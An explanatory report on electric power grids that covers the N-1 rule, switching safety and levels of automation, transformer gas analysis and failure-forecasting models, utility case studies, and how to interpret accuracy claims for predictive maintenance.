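# AI Predictive Maintenance and Automated Switching in Electric Power Grids

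## How does a power grid work, and who decides what to switch?

Predictive maintenance of a power grid uses sensor readings and records of past failures to forecast which equipment is likely to break, so that crews can inspect or repair it beforehand. Automated switching lets software open or close the switches that connect, disconnect and reroute power. A forecast that a transformer may fail, or that a line will be overloaded by six o'clock, is often a reason to switch something, but whether switching is a good idea depends on the state of the rest of the grid at that moment.

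### Lines, substations and the paths power takes

The transmission network carries bulk power over long distances at high voltage, and the distribution network delivers it from there to homes and businesses. A grid company is an organisation that runs either network. Generators typically produce power at 10,000 to 25,000 volts, according to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US federal energy regulator. Transformers raise the voltage to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for transmission, then lower it near the customers. High voltage reduces the power lost as heat. A line's losses grow with the square of the current, and doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, which cuts the losses to a quarter.

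Power lines meet at substations, where circuit breakers connect lines and transformers to busbars, heavy metal conductors that act as a common junction. The breakers are switches strong enough to interrupt the current even during a short circuit. Many substations have two busbars joined by a breaker called the bus coupler. When the coupler is closed, the whole substation is one electrical point. Opening it splits the substation into two points, each connected to some of the lines. This changes the grid's pattern of connections, which engineers call its topology, without building or removing a line. Opening or closing any breaker or switch is called a switching action.

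Power spreads over every path between the generators and the consumers, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. More of it takes the paths with lower impedance, which is the alternating-current version of resistance. Suppose two parallel lines carry 600 megawatts from a power station to a city. If the lines are identical, each carries 300. If the second has twice the impedance of the first, the first carries 400 and the second 200, whatever their ratings. The first line can therefore reach its limit while the second still has room. To relieve the first line, someone has to change the generation, the demand or the topology, and then work out where the power will go instead. That calculation is called a power flow, and it finds the voltages and line loadings from those three inputs.

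### Limits and the N-1 rule

Current heats a line, making the metal expand and the line sag. If the line sags into a tree, it short-circuits, and enough heat can damage it permanently. So each line has a thermal rating for normal operation and usually a higher emergency rating for a limited time, such as two or four hours. Voltage must also stay within limits, because low voltage can damage motors or, at worst, collapse across a whole area, while high voltage can make current arc across the insulation. A region can reach its voltage limit with no line overloaded, because reactive power, which helps hold voltage up, is hard to send over long distances and has to come from nearby equipment. The grid also has stability limits, which keep all the generators turning in step.

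As well as staying within these limits, the grid must keep working if it loses any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. This second requirement is called the N-1 rule, and most transmission grid companies run their networks by it, according to Luleå University of Technology's *Operational risk assessment of transmission systems* (2023). Fingrid's *Maintaining system security* explains that Finland applies the rule to its meshed 400 and 220 kilovolt network, where an ordinary single fault must not interrupt production or consumption, though rarer combinations of faults may.

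Say two identical lines feed a city, each with a normal rating of 500 megawatts and an emergency rating of 600. The city draws 800 megawatts, split equally between them. Each line is well within its normal rating, so no overload alarm sounds. If lightning takes out one line, the other immediately carries all 800, a third more than its emergency rating, and is likely to fail too. The grid was therefore breaking the N-1 rule before the lightning struck, even though neither line was overloaded. To comply, the grid company has to hold the combined flow to 600, perhaps by running a power station inside the city, even though the two normal ratings add up to 1,000.

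If a line trips while the flow is at 600, the surviving line is above its normal rating but within its emergency one. In the United States, FERC explains, the grid must then return to normal limits as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most, and to a state in which it could also survive the next-worst loss. The European rule, quoted in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, is looser and requires the grid company to start restoring compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable". With one line left, the next loss would leave the city with none, which is a good reason to give a city more than two lines.

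### Who acts, and how fast

The fastest switching decisions are automated because stability problems can develop in milliseconds, too quickly for a person to respond. A protection relay measures current and voltage and, when it detects a fault, trips a breaker within a fraction of a second. Many relays also reclose the breaker after a preset delay, since the cause may have been a branch that has already fallen clear. If the fault is still there, the breaker opens again and stays open until a crew has dealt with it.

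Control-room operators monitor the grid and order switching, often with only minutes to act. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, gives examples of their deadlines: immediate action when a breach threatens the wider interconnected grid, five minutes for a severe frequency deviation, and thirty minutes for some voltage limits. One large disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, so operators may face several of these deadlines at once.

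Planners run seasonal studies up to twelve months ahead, outage studies up to 45 days ahead, and then weekly, next-day and look-ahead studies as forecasts become more certain. Maintenance staff mostly work on a timescale of weeks or months, partly because they need a planned outage to work on most equipment.

In the United States, reliability coordinators each oversee a wide area of the grid and typically have the highest authority. About 174 transmission grid companies (officially "transmission operators") and about 101 balancing authorities, which keep generation equal to demand, rank below them. A switching action in one company's territory changes the flows in its neighbour's, so a control-room operator often has to make a phone call before giving an order.

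When something is about to exceed a limit, the control-room operator can change generation, change the topology, or reduce demand. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, who work for the French transmission grid company RTE, point out in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that switching is quick, while starting a power station can take hours. Cassiadoro and colleagues nonetheless found that control rooms underuse topology changes because their usual software has no application that searches for useful reconfigurations. Instead, according to Marot and colleagues, operators think of possible fixes from experience, try them one by one in a simulator, and pick one that works. Learning a new area of the grid well enough to do this can take months. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues give much the same description in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical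 Infrastructures* (2025).

### What the control room can see

Measurements reach the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that also carries commands back out to the equipment. The raw measurements are incomplete and slightly inconsistent, and now and then one is plainly wrong. A program called a state estimator turns them into a single best picture of the grid. In its usual form it looks for the set of voltages $x$ that minimises

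$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ is what meter $i$ reports, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter ought to read if the voltages were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error. Precise meters therefore count for more. If two meters on the same line report 400 and 420 megawatts, and the first has half the typical error of the second, the estimate comes out at 404 (ignoring losses and every other measurement). The same method fills in values for places with no working meter.

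Contingency analysis then checks this picture against the N-1 rule. The software removes one element, runs a power flow, lists any limits that the remaining equipment would exceed, then puts the element back and repeats this for the next. IEEE's *Power system security* notes that a large transmission grid may have tens of thousands of branches and hundreds of credible losses to check. US standards require a fresh assessment at least every 30 minutes.

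The estimate behind all of this has known weaknesses. To make its numbers balance, the state estimator adds small fictitious loads around the network. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that each is minor but that together they can distort the result. They also note that the real-time model includes individual breakers, while the model planners use often leaves them out, so planners' studies can't show what happens when a substation splits in two. Such a split happened at one European substation when a bus coupler opened. Lines overloaded, and the grid broke into two islands within 20 seconds. Any program that recommends switching starts from the same kind of estimate, so it needs the breakers in its model and a way to detect errors in the estimate.

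### A normal switching order

Most switching is routine. Grid companies carry out switching programmes every day, usually to take equipment out of service for work, and some of them simulate the steps beforehand. The order of the steps matters because people are about to put their hands on the line. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, sets out the sequence:

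1. The person in charge of the crew asks the control-room operator to de-energise a particular line or piece of equipment.
2. A qualified person identifies every source that could feed it, including backfeed (power arriving from the far side, for instance from a customer's generator). The control-room operator has the switches opened in the proper order, disabled and tagged.
3. Field staff lock open, or otherwise disable, any switch that outsiders could reach.
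4. The control-room operator disables and tags automatic devices such as reclosers, and sets remote-controlled switches to local control.
5. Field staff test the line to confirm that it is dead.
6. They earth it, connecting the conductors to the ground so that a mistaken re-energisation sends current into the earth and trips the protection.

If any required step is missing, the crew has to treat the line as live. After the work, no one may energise the line until the person in charge has warned the workers, checked that they are clear, had the earths removed and handed the line back.

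Automation affects step four most directly. In a power flow calculation, a line out for repair looks like spare capacity. A program that could close the line's breaker remotely to relieve an overload would put the crew's lives at risk, even if its calculations were correct. The tags and locks therefore have to block commands from software as well as from people.

### From a forecast to a moving switch

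Using a model to change the grid involves four steps, and "automated" can refer to any of them. Prediction estimates how likely an event is, such as a one-in-ten chance that a transformer fails within three months. Recommendation proposes a response, such as closing one breaker and opening another to shift load onto a neighbouring transformer. Approval is a person's sign-off before execution. Execution sends the command and moves the breakers. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a model can forecast an overload correctly, but a second program can propose a fix that overloads a different line.

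Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, drew a similar division between acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and argued that designers should choose how far to automate each one separately. Their work also popularised a ten-level scale of automation. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, reproduces a version of the scale, running from no assistance at all to a system that acts with no human involvement. For switching, four levels cover the differences that matter:

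| Level | What the software does | If the person does nothing | Place on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Offers options or suggests one; a person does the switching | Nothing happens | 2 to 4 |
| Approval required | Prepares the action and carries it out after sign-off | Nothing happens | 5 |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the action, waits a set time, then carries it out | The action goes ahead | 6 |
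| Automatic | Carries out the action and may report it afterwards | The action goes ahead | 7 to 10 |

The biggest jump is from requiring an operator's approval to acting unless the operator vetoes, because the system then goes ahead when the operator doesn't respond. A control-room operator busy with another alarm will miss a useful action under the first arrangement and let a bad one through under the second.

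Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. It presents evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the operator. Automatic systems include protection relays, most remedial action schemes (pre-programmed logic that trips lines, generators or load when a defined condition occurs) and some FLISR systems, which isolate a faulted section of a distribution line and restore power to the rest.

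The FAA standard advises that when risk and uncertainty are high, automation should only suggest an action. Automatic relays fit this advice even though a great deal depends on them, because their task involves little uncertainty (a short circuit usually looks very different from normal load) and no person could do it in time. Rerouting power around an overload that may arrive in an hour involves more ways to be wrong and leaves more time to check.

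A maintenance forecast usually leaves even more time, which is one reason it tends to lead to an inspection. Another reason is that equipment failures are rare in any given month, and the FAA standard points out that even a very sensitive warning system can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Sending someone to take an oil sample is an easy way to check the forecast. Disconnecting the equipment is a more serious step because it removes the margin that the N-1 rule protects. If the grid company takes one of the city's two lines out of service on a suspicion, the city depends on the other, just as if the first had failed.

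An urgent disconnection makes sense when new measurements suggest that a fault is developing over hours rather than months, and when the failure would be violent or hard to undo. The standard example is gas building up quickly in a transformer's oil. A large transformer can burn, and FERC notes that the biggest ones are costly to replace because of their size, unique designs and long manufacturing times. The decision then passes from the maintenance staff to the control-room operator, who must check whether the grid can meet the N-1 rule without the transformer, shift load or start generation if it can't, and only then open the breakers. Sometimes the grid can't be made secure first, and the grid company has to weigh a probable loss of the transformer against a possible loss of supply. If the fault develops too fast for anyone to make that decision, the protection relay trips the transformer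 automatically.

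## How do models predict that equipment will fail?

Failure forecasts follow similar steps for all equipment. A sensor or a crew records a measurement, and a program discards faulty readings and turns the rest into features, the numbers a model takes as input. Developers label each past example according to whether a failure followed. The model learns which features tend to come before failures, then scores the equipment in service. Maintenance planners get a ranked list and issue work orders for some of the equipment on it.

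### From a sensor reading to a work order

Monitors on large transformers can measure the gases in the oil every few hours, but some readings will be wrong because a sensor drifts or a data link drops out. Others will be correct but misleading. For example, filtering the oil removes the gas, but the fault that produced it may remain. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, plans to study in 2026 how to interpret online gas readings despite dropouts and measurement errors. *Online Dissolved Gas Analysis (DGA) Monitoring System* (2019) reports that after years of comparing online readings with manual samples, the US grid company Dominion Energy simply bases its alarms on the three gases whose readings it trusts most: hydrogen, ethylene and acetylene.

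Developers turn the cleaned readings into features such as the latest level of each gas, its rise over the past month, and the transformer's age and load. A feature must use only information that was available on the date of the forecast. Suppose developers train a model to forecast failures from records as of 1 January, but the file includes an oil test from March, after the transformer broke down. The model will do very well in testing and much worse in service, where results from later oil tests aren't yet available.

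Failures are also hard to label. A transformer may leave service because it burned, because a relay tripped it, or because an engineer replaced it after a poor oil test. If developers count the replacement as a failure, the model partly learns to predict the engineer's decisions. If they count it as a success, the model learns that bad oil is harmless. Often the only record of why a transformer was removed is a comment in a work order, so EPRI is developing software that sorts these comments into standard categories.

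To turn scores into a work list, planners also need to know the consequences of each failure. A transformer with a 2 per cent chance of failing next year and 10,000 customers behind it would cause 200 customer interruptions on average. One with a 6 per cent chance and 1,000 customers would cause 60. Planners therefore put the first transformer higher on the list, even though it is less likely to fail. They still have to check that a crew is free and that the grid can meet the N-1 rule while the transformer is out of service.

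### What the sensors measure

Partial discharge is a small spark that crosses only part of the insulation. It gives off a current pulse, electromagnetic waves and sound, which electrical and acoustic sensors can detect. Zahra, Imdad and colleagues (2025), in a review of methods for assessing transformers, report that the pulses' size, number per second and timing within the alternating-current cycle vary with the type of discharge.

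Temperature is most useful alongside load. A reading of 80 °C may be normal for a transformer at full load on a hot afternoon but a sign of a fault at half load on a cool night. A program can estimate the normal temperature for the load and weather, then use the difference between the measured and estimated temperatures as an input to the prediction model.

A circuit breaker may sit idle for months and then have to open within a few hundredths of a second. Dried lubricant or a weak coil can slow it down. Many protection relays already log the trip command and the moment the current stops, so the grid company can often measure the delay without adding a sensor. EPRI plans to develop algorithms that compare each breaker's operations with its history, predict when a future operation will be unacceptable, and trigger maintenance.

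Grid companies use drones to photograph the insulators and fittings on overhead lines. An image model marks what looks like a cracked insulator or a rusted clamp, and an inspector checks the picture. Satellite images cover more ground in less detail, which makes them suitable for monitoring vegetation. Images from successive seasons show where trees are growing towards a line. Neither kind of image can show a defect inside a cable joint or a transformer tank, but current and voltage waveforms sometimes can, because a loose connection briefly distorts them. A branch brushing against a wire also distorts them.

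### Gases in transformer oil

In most large transformers, the windings are made of paper-wrapped conductors and sit in oil. Heat and electrical discharges break the oil and paper down into gases, which dissolve in the oil. Dissolved gas analysis measures these gases to detect overheating or discharges. A crew can take an oil sample while the transformer is running and send it to a laboratory, or the grid company can attach a monitor to the tank.

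The mixture depends mainly on temperature. Ward, El-Faraskoury and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Precise Interpretation of Oil Transformers via Novel Combined Techniques*, give approximate temperatures at which each gas starts to form in the oil:

| Gas | When it forms | What a high share usually suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | From about 150 °C, and in discharges | Partial discharge, if there is little else |
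| Methane | From about 150 °C | Mild overheating |
| Ethane | From about 250 °C | Mild overheating |
| Ethylene | From about 350 °C | Severe overheating |
| Acetylene | From 500 to 700 °C, in quantity above 700 °C | Arcing, or an extremely hot spot |
| Carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide | When paper breaks down, at lower temperatures than oil | Ageing or overheated paper |

There are exceptions to most of these rules. Michel Duval, a Canadian engineer, compared gas readings with what inspectors found when they opened faulty equipment. In *A Review of Faults Detectable by Gas-in-Oil Analysis in Transformers* (2002), he warns that some oils give off hydrogen and methane when they first get warm, until the gases level off, typically at between 5 and 250 parts per million. A healthy new transformer can therefore look faulty. The tap changer, a switch that adjusts the transformer's voltage under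 load, produces 1 to 4 parts per million of acetylene every time it interrupts the current, so a level of acetylene that would be alarming in the main tank is normal in the tap changer's own oil.

Gas analysis can miss weak sparks in the oil because they produce so little gas. By Duval's figures, a 100-millijoule partial discharge adds only about 0.1 parts per million, roughly the smallest amount factory tests can detect. Electrical and acoustic sensors can catch such discharges before they damage the paper insulation. Gas analysis becomes more useful once the damage has started.

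### The Duval triangle

Duval also devised the best-known way of reading the gases, a triangular chart that appears in IEC 60599, the international standard on the subject. It uses only acetylene, ethylene and methane. If their concentrations are $x$, $y$ and $z$ parts per million, their shares are

$$\%\text{C}_2\text{H}_2 = \frac{100x}{x+y+z}, \qquad \%\text{C}_2\text{H}_4 = \frac{100y}{x+y+z}, \qquad \%\text{CH}_4 = \frac{100z}{x+y+z}.$$

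The three shares fix a point on the chart, and the zone around that point gives the fault type. The zones have these boundaries:

| Zone | Fault | Boundaries, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Partial discharge of the corona type | Methane 98 or more |
| T1 | Overheating below 300 °C | Acetylene below 4, ethylene below 20, methane below 98 |
| T2 | Overheating from 300 to 700 °C | Acetylene below 4, ethylene 20 to 50 |
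| T3 | Overheating above 700 °C | Acetylene below 15, ethylene 50 or more |
| D1 | Low-energy discharge | Acetylene 13 or more, ethylene below 23 |
| D2 | High-energy discharge | Acetylene 13 or more with ethylene 23 to 40, or acetylene 29 or more with ethylene above 40 |
| DT | Mixture of overheating and discharge | The rest of the triangle |

Suppose a sample contains 60 parts per million of methane, 120 of ethylene and 20 of acetylene. The total is 200, so the shares are 30, 60 and 10 per cent. Ethylene is above 50 per cent and acetylene below 15, which puts the sample in T3 and suggests a hot spot above 700 °C. In Duval's inspected cases, T3 readings generally came from hot spots in the oil rather than the paper, with causes such as burnt core laminations, stray currents circulating in bolts or clamps, and bad contacts.

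The triangle has no zone for a healthy transformer, as *Discernment of transformer oil stray gassing anomalies using machine learning classification techniques* points out. A sample with a hundredth of each gas would land on the same point and get the same diagnosis, so engineers must first check that the amounts are abnormal. This sample's acetylene is well above Dominion's highest alarm level, which starts at 10 parts per million. Its ethylene is only past the first level, 66.6, and the highest starts at 200. A scoring table that Zahra and colleagues reproduce is stricter and puts anything above 3 parts per million of acetylene in its worst category. An acetylene reading of 5 would fall in that category but trigger only the mildest of Dominion's three alarms.

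### What a learned classifier adds

Because the triangle's zones have sharp borders, a small measurement error can change the diagnosis. With 31 parts per million of acetylene instead of 20, the example would be at 14.7 per cent acetylene and still in T3. With 33, it would be at 15.5 per cent and count as a mixed fault. Kashiwagi, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Prognostics and Health Management of Power Transformers*, account for this by drawing many plausible sets of gas values and counting how many land in each zone. If the acetylene reading is 31 parts per million with a standard deviation of 2, and the other gases are exact, about 65 per cent of draws fall in T3 and 35 per cent in the mixed zone. An engineer who sees those figures knows to look for signs of arcing as well as overheating.

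That method keeps Duval's borders. A learned classifier draws its own, from gas readings paired with the faults that inspectors found. A typical neural network takes in five or more gases, including the hydrogen and ethane that the triangle ignores, and gives each fault type $k$ a score $s_k$. It then converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The network converts scores of 2 for severe overheating, 1 for a mixed fault and 0 for arcing into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the actual fault. The borders between fault types can curve, depend on all the gases at once, and reflect the grid company's own transformers, if the company has enough inspected faults to train the network on.

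Other methods combine several existing rules. Ward and colleagues took a majority vote among the triangle and two statistical methods, and used the more accurate statistical method when all three disagreed. On 532 Egyptian samples, the combination was right 85 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for the triangle alone. The more accurate statistical method scored 83 per cent by itself, so voting added only about two percentage points. Ward and colleagues describe those samples as their training data, so new transformers would be a harder test.

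*An adaptive multi-fuzzy logic model for diagnosing transformer faults* (Nguyen, Le and Phung, 2025) combines five older methods, including the triangle. The model uses fuzzy logic, in which a gas ratio near a border can belong 30 per cent to one category and 70 per cent to the next. It gives more weight to the methods that did best on samples with known faults. It can still reach a diagnosis when one method gives no answer, and it can report overheating and discharge together.

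All of these methods depend on inspected faults, which are scarce because most transformers never develop a serious one and opening a suspect unit is expensive. Some developers generate artificial examples of the rarer faults to balance the training data. This can keep a model from missing a rare fault, but it adds no new evidence about how the fault behaves. IEC's *Mineral oil-filled electrical equipment in service* (2022) still calls for engineers to combine gas results with site knowledge, according to its catalogue entry.

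### Health indices

A fault type helps a crew decide what to inspect, but it gives a planner no way to compare 1,000 transformers. Many grid companies use a health index for this, a single score that combines gas results with oil quality, paper condition, age and sometimes load. In its simplest form it is a weighted average:

$$H = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score for one item and $w_i$ its weight. One set of weights for paper condition in Zahra and colleagues' review gives 0.234 to age, 0.214 to furans (chemicals that ageing paper releases into the oil) and 0.171 to the ratio of carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide. Scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. A 45-year-old transformer scores 4 for age. If it also scores 3 for furans and 2 for the gas ratio, the average is 3.1.

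Experts usually choose the weights, and the scales differ between indices. *An integrated fuzzy logic approach*, for example, uses a score from 0 to 75 and treats 35 as the point where a transformer passes from healthy to faulty. An average can also hide an urgent problem. A young transformer with excellent paper insulation and a sudden rise in acetylene may get a better overall score than an old one that is ageing normally, although it is in more immediate danger. Grid companies therefore need separate alarms for rapid changes in gas levels. Engineers also can't tell from a score of 3.1 whether to act this month or in five years, unless someone has compared past scores with later failures.

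### The probability of failure within a period

A hazard model does have a time attached. The hazard $h_t$ is the chance that a piece of equipment fails in month $t$, given that it has survived until then. The chance of surviving that month is $1-h_t$, and the chance of surviving a whole year is the product of the twelve monthly chances. So

$$P(\text{failure within 12 months}) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{12}(1-h_t).$$

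Suppose a transformer has a worsening fault, and its hazard is 1 per cent a month for six months and then 3 per cent a month for six more. Its chance of surviving the year is $0.99^6 \times 0.97^6 = 0.784$, which leaves a 21.6 per cent chance of failure. Adding up the monthly hazards would give 24 per cent, which is too high because each month's hazard applies only if the transformer has survived the earlier months.

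To link the hazard to sensor data, developers often use a logistic formula:

$$\log\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \alpha_t + \beta_1 x_{1t} + \beta_2 x_{2t} + \dots$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets the underlying risk at each age, the $x$ values are features, and the $\beta$ values are their weights. If the feature "acetylene rose this month" has a weight of 0.7, a rise roughly doubles the odds of failure. The training file has one row for each month that each transformer was in service, labelled 1 if the transformer failed that month and 0 if it didn't. Developers can replace the formula with decision trees or a neural network trained on the same rows.

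The monthly rows solve a problem found in almost every maintenance database, where most of the equipment hasn't failed yet. Statisticians call records of unfailed equipment censored, because the failure date comes after the data ends. Say a grid company has one year of records for ten transformers. Two fail, in months 6 and 10. Four survive all twelve months. The other four enter service halfway through the year and have survived six months when the records end.

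Dropping the eight survivors leaves two failures in 16 months of service, a hazard of 12.5 per cent a month and an 80 per cent chance of failure within a year. Counting two failures among ten transformers gives 20 per cent, but this assumes the four newcomers will survive their next six months. Including every transformer's months of service gives two failures in 88 months, a hazard of 2.3 per cent a month. If the hazard is constant, the chance of failure within a year is 24 per cent. With only two failures, this estimate is very uncertain, but it avoids the biases of the other two methods.

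This treatment assumes that equipment leaving the records is no riskier than similar equipment that stays. Planned replacement often violates this assumption, because engineers tend to remove the transformers that worry them most. The model can largely correct for this if its features include whatever worried the engineers. If they acted on something nobody recorded, such as a strange noise, the forecasts will be too optimistic.

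A single grid company may also have too few failures to estimate the risk at each age. EPRI pools records from US and international companies and is still working in 2026 to estimate how failure rates change with age for groups of transformers. Its members can use these estimates to plan spares and budgets. Group averages are less useful for deciding which transformer needs a crew this month, since two transformers of the same age can be in very different condition.

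Some tools report remaining life instead. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Revolutionizing energy grid maintenance*, the researcher Feng Qiu describes models that estimate how many years, months and weeks equipment has left. A single figure can make equipment seem safer than it is. If a piece of equipment has a constant 2 per cent chance of failing each month, its average remaining life is 50 months, but it has a 21.5 per cent chance of failing in the first year.

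### Forecasting the gas itself

Predicting failures with a hazard model that uses gas readings is difficult because next month's readings don't exist yet. Developers can train the model to forecast the whole period from today's readings, or they can forecast the gas levels. Kashiwagi and colleagues forecast the gas levels. Their program first checks whether any gas has passed a level that only 10 per cent of transformers exceed. It then uses a window of past readings, ideally about 50 or more, to check whether the gas is also rising unusually fast. It starts a forecast only if both are true.

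The forecast uses an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that predicts the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors. A simple version, for a gas level $y_t$ that keeps rising, is

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the change that the model failed to predict. If the last rise was 4 parts per million, $\phi$ is 0.5 and the last error was zero, the expected next rise is 2. Past errors also show how wide a range to put around the forecast, and the range widens further into the future. The program then calculates how much of that range lies above a "pre-failure" concentration, a danger level from the engineering association CIGRE. A low probability leads to continued monitoring, a moderate one to an inspection, and a high one to repair, replacement or a scheduled shutdown.

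The method needs no labelled failures, so it suits a grid company that has had only a few. But its "probability of failure" is actually the probability that a gas will pass a threshold. A transformer can fail without the gas reaching that level, for example after a lightning strike, or keep running for years after the gas has passed it. The paper tests the method on two past cases, using gas values read off published charts. One was an experimental oil tank that lost gas to the air, and the other was a 345-kilovolt transformer in which engineers found charred paper after a shutdown. Two cases can show that the calculation works but are too few to show how often a 30 per cent forecast comes true.

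### Con Edison's feeder rankings

Con Edison, which supplies New York City, was an early user of machine learning for maintenance. Its underground feeders are high-voltage distribution cables that run from substations to local networks. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Huang and colleagues, 2012) describes a general process for turning the company's historical records into failure forecasts. The equipment was extremely varied. At least 5 per cent of Manhattan's low-voltage cables dated from before 1930, and Rudin and colleagues note that a few high-voltage sections from Thomas Edison's time were still in use.

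The system ranked the feeders without needing an exact probability for each. Gross, Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues (2009), in *Ranking electrical feeders of the New York power grid*, used three learning methods for this. One of them, RankBoost, compares pairs. For every feeder $i$ that failed and every feeder $j$ that didn't, it tries to give $i$ the higher score $f$, by minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} e^{-(f(x_i)-f(x_j))}.$$

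If the failed feeder scores 2 and the healthy one 1, the pair adds 0.37 to the total. If the scores are reversed, it adds 2.72. Another method, martingale boosting, puts each feeder through a series of simple tests and ranks it by how many come out positive. The third, a support vector machine, finds the boundary that best separates past failures from the rest and scores each feeder by its distance from that boundary.

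A patent by Roger Anderson and his co-inventors describes how the company could use the results. The software ranks feeders using inputs that include static data about each feeder and data that change with conditions. It updates the ranking and displays it to engineers and control-room operators, who can use it to set repair priorities or redirect power flows. Redirecting power needs more caution, because the top-ranked feeder may still be unlikely to fail today, and moving its load puts more strain on others.

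The patent also includes a feedback loop to evaluate how the grid responds to the work. This matters because if a crew repairs the top-ranked feeder and it then runs for years, the ranking looks like a false alarm unless the records show the repair.

The collaboration later moved beyond feeders. Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014) describe how they supported Con Edison's inspection and repair programme and its replacement of manhole covers with vented ones, which let gas and smoke escape. They used records dating back to the 1880s and free text typed by dispatchers. More recent work covers the company's roughly 28,000 network transformers. It uses a model that combines several kinds of data and works even when many readings are missing.

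### Waveform monitoring at Texas A&M

B. Don Russell, Carl Benner and colleagues at Texas A&M University developed Distribution Fault Anticipation, a system that looks for electrical signs that equipment has already begun to fail, rather than using age and history to estimate which equipment is likely to fail. A recorder in the substation connects to the existing current and voltage sensors, so one device can monitor a whole distribution line and its branches.

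The recorder detects small departures from the normal waveform, including many that are too weak or too brief to trip a breaker. It saves the waveform around each one, and software compares its shape with the patterns that known causes produce. A failing clamp tends to produce small, erratic changes in current as its contact opens and closes. A branch that swings into a line in the wind causes short bursts of high current, perhaps days apart. A worn capacitor switch produces a different pattern.

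Repeated faults are an important clue that equipment may fail. A protection relay may clear a brief fault and restore the line within seconds, so nobody has a reason to investigate. If three such faults in a month involve the same wire and nearly the same current, they probably have the same cause, so the software groups them.

The size of the current also helps locate the fault. If the voltage is 7,200 volts and the fault draws 1,800 amps, the impedance is 7,200 divided by 1,800, or 4 ohms. If the supply up to the substation accounts for 1 ohm and the line adds 0.6 ohms per kilometre, the fault is about 5 kilometres from the substation. A real calculation also has to allow for changes of wire along the route and for the resistance of the fault itself. On a line with several branches, more than one place may be that far away, so the resulting work order is often for a crew to search a few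 short stretches of line for the damage.

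## How accurate are failure predictions in service?

Suppose a grid company has 10,000 transformers and 100 of them fail in a year. That 1 per cent is the base rate. A model warns of 80 of the 100 failures, so its recall, the share of failures it warned of, is 80 per cent. It also warns about 5 per cent of the 9,900 transformers that don't fail, which is its false-positive rate. The year's results look like this:

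| | Fails | Doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No warning | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

Only 80 of the 575 warnings are right, so the model's precision is about 14 per cent. Its overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 transformers it classified correctly, is about 95 per cent, which is lower than the 99 per cent a model would score if it never gave a warning.

With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $\pi$, the general formula is

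$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When failures are rare, precision depends more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Raising recall from 80 to 100 per cent would increase precision to only 17 per cent, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5 to 1 per cent would increase it to 45 per cent.

### Inspecting or disconnecting

If each warning leads to an inspection, crews make about seven visits for every transformer that was going to fail. The inspections can still save money. For example, if an unexpected failure costs $200,000 more than a planned repair, the average warning is worth at most 14 per cent of that, or about $28,000, and an oil sample costs far less.

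A disconnection can easily cost more, since the grid company may have to run an expensive power station to keep meeting the N-1 rule. If every warning took a transformer out of service for a week, the 495 false alarms would keep nine or ten healthy transformers disconnected at any time. Switching equipment off and on can also do harm. Rudin and colleagues found that, for about six weeks after an outage, feeders at Con Edison were more likely to fail.

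Too many inspections and repairs can also delay urgent work. CPUC's *ISM Status Update Report 7* (2025), an independent monitor's report for California's utility regulator, describes a possible case at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian grid company. PG&E began inspecting more of its lines by drone and found thousands of old fuses that were low on the liquid that extinguishes the electrical arc when a fuse blows. It had typically had about 100 open repair orders for this problem, but in 2023 and 2024 it created roughly 6,800, each with a 90-day deadline. PG&E said that crews may have put off repairing more dangerous faults as a result. The fuse faults were real, but most weren't urgent. From 2021 to mid-2024 these fuses had started three fires, against 50 for other types, so PG&E extended the deadline to a year.

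### What "98% accuracy" could mean

The software company C3 AI advertises "98% accuracy in detecting future failure events" for a large US grid company. According to C3 AI's *Predictive Maintenance for Electric Grid*, its software monitors 10,000 transformers and 22,000 circuit breakers there, and transformer failures have fallen by 48 per cent.

If 98 per cent is overall accuracy and 1 per cent of the equipment fails each year, the software does worse than a model that never warns, which would be 99 per cent accurate. If 98 per cent is recall, the software catches 98 of every 100 failures, but it could still give false alarms for 20 per cent of the healthy equipment. With 10,000 transformers, that would mean 1,980 false alarms, and precision, the share of warnings that are correct, would be below 5 per cent. If 98 per cent is precision, nearly every warning is correct, but the software might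 issue only 50 warnings a year and miss half the failures.

C3 AI does not say how many warnings the software issued, how many of the flagged transformers failed, or how many failed without a warning. It also does not give the time window, define a failure, or say how well the grid company's old alarm rules performed on the same equipment. A buyer would need all of this to judge the claim.

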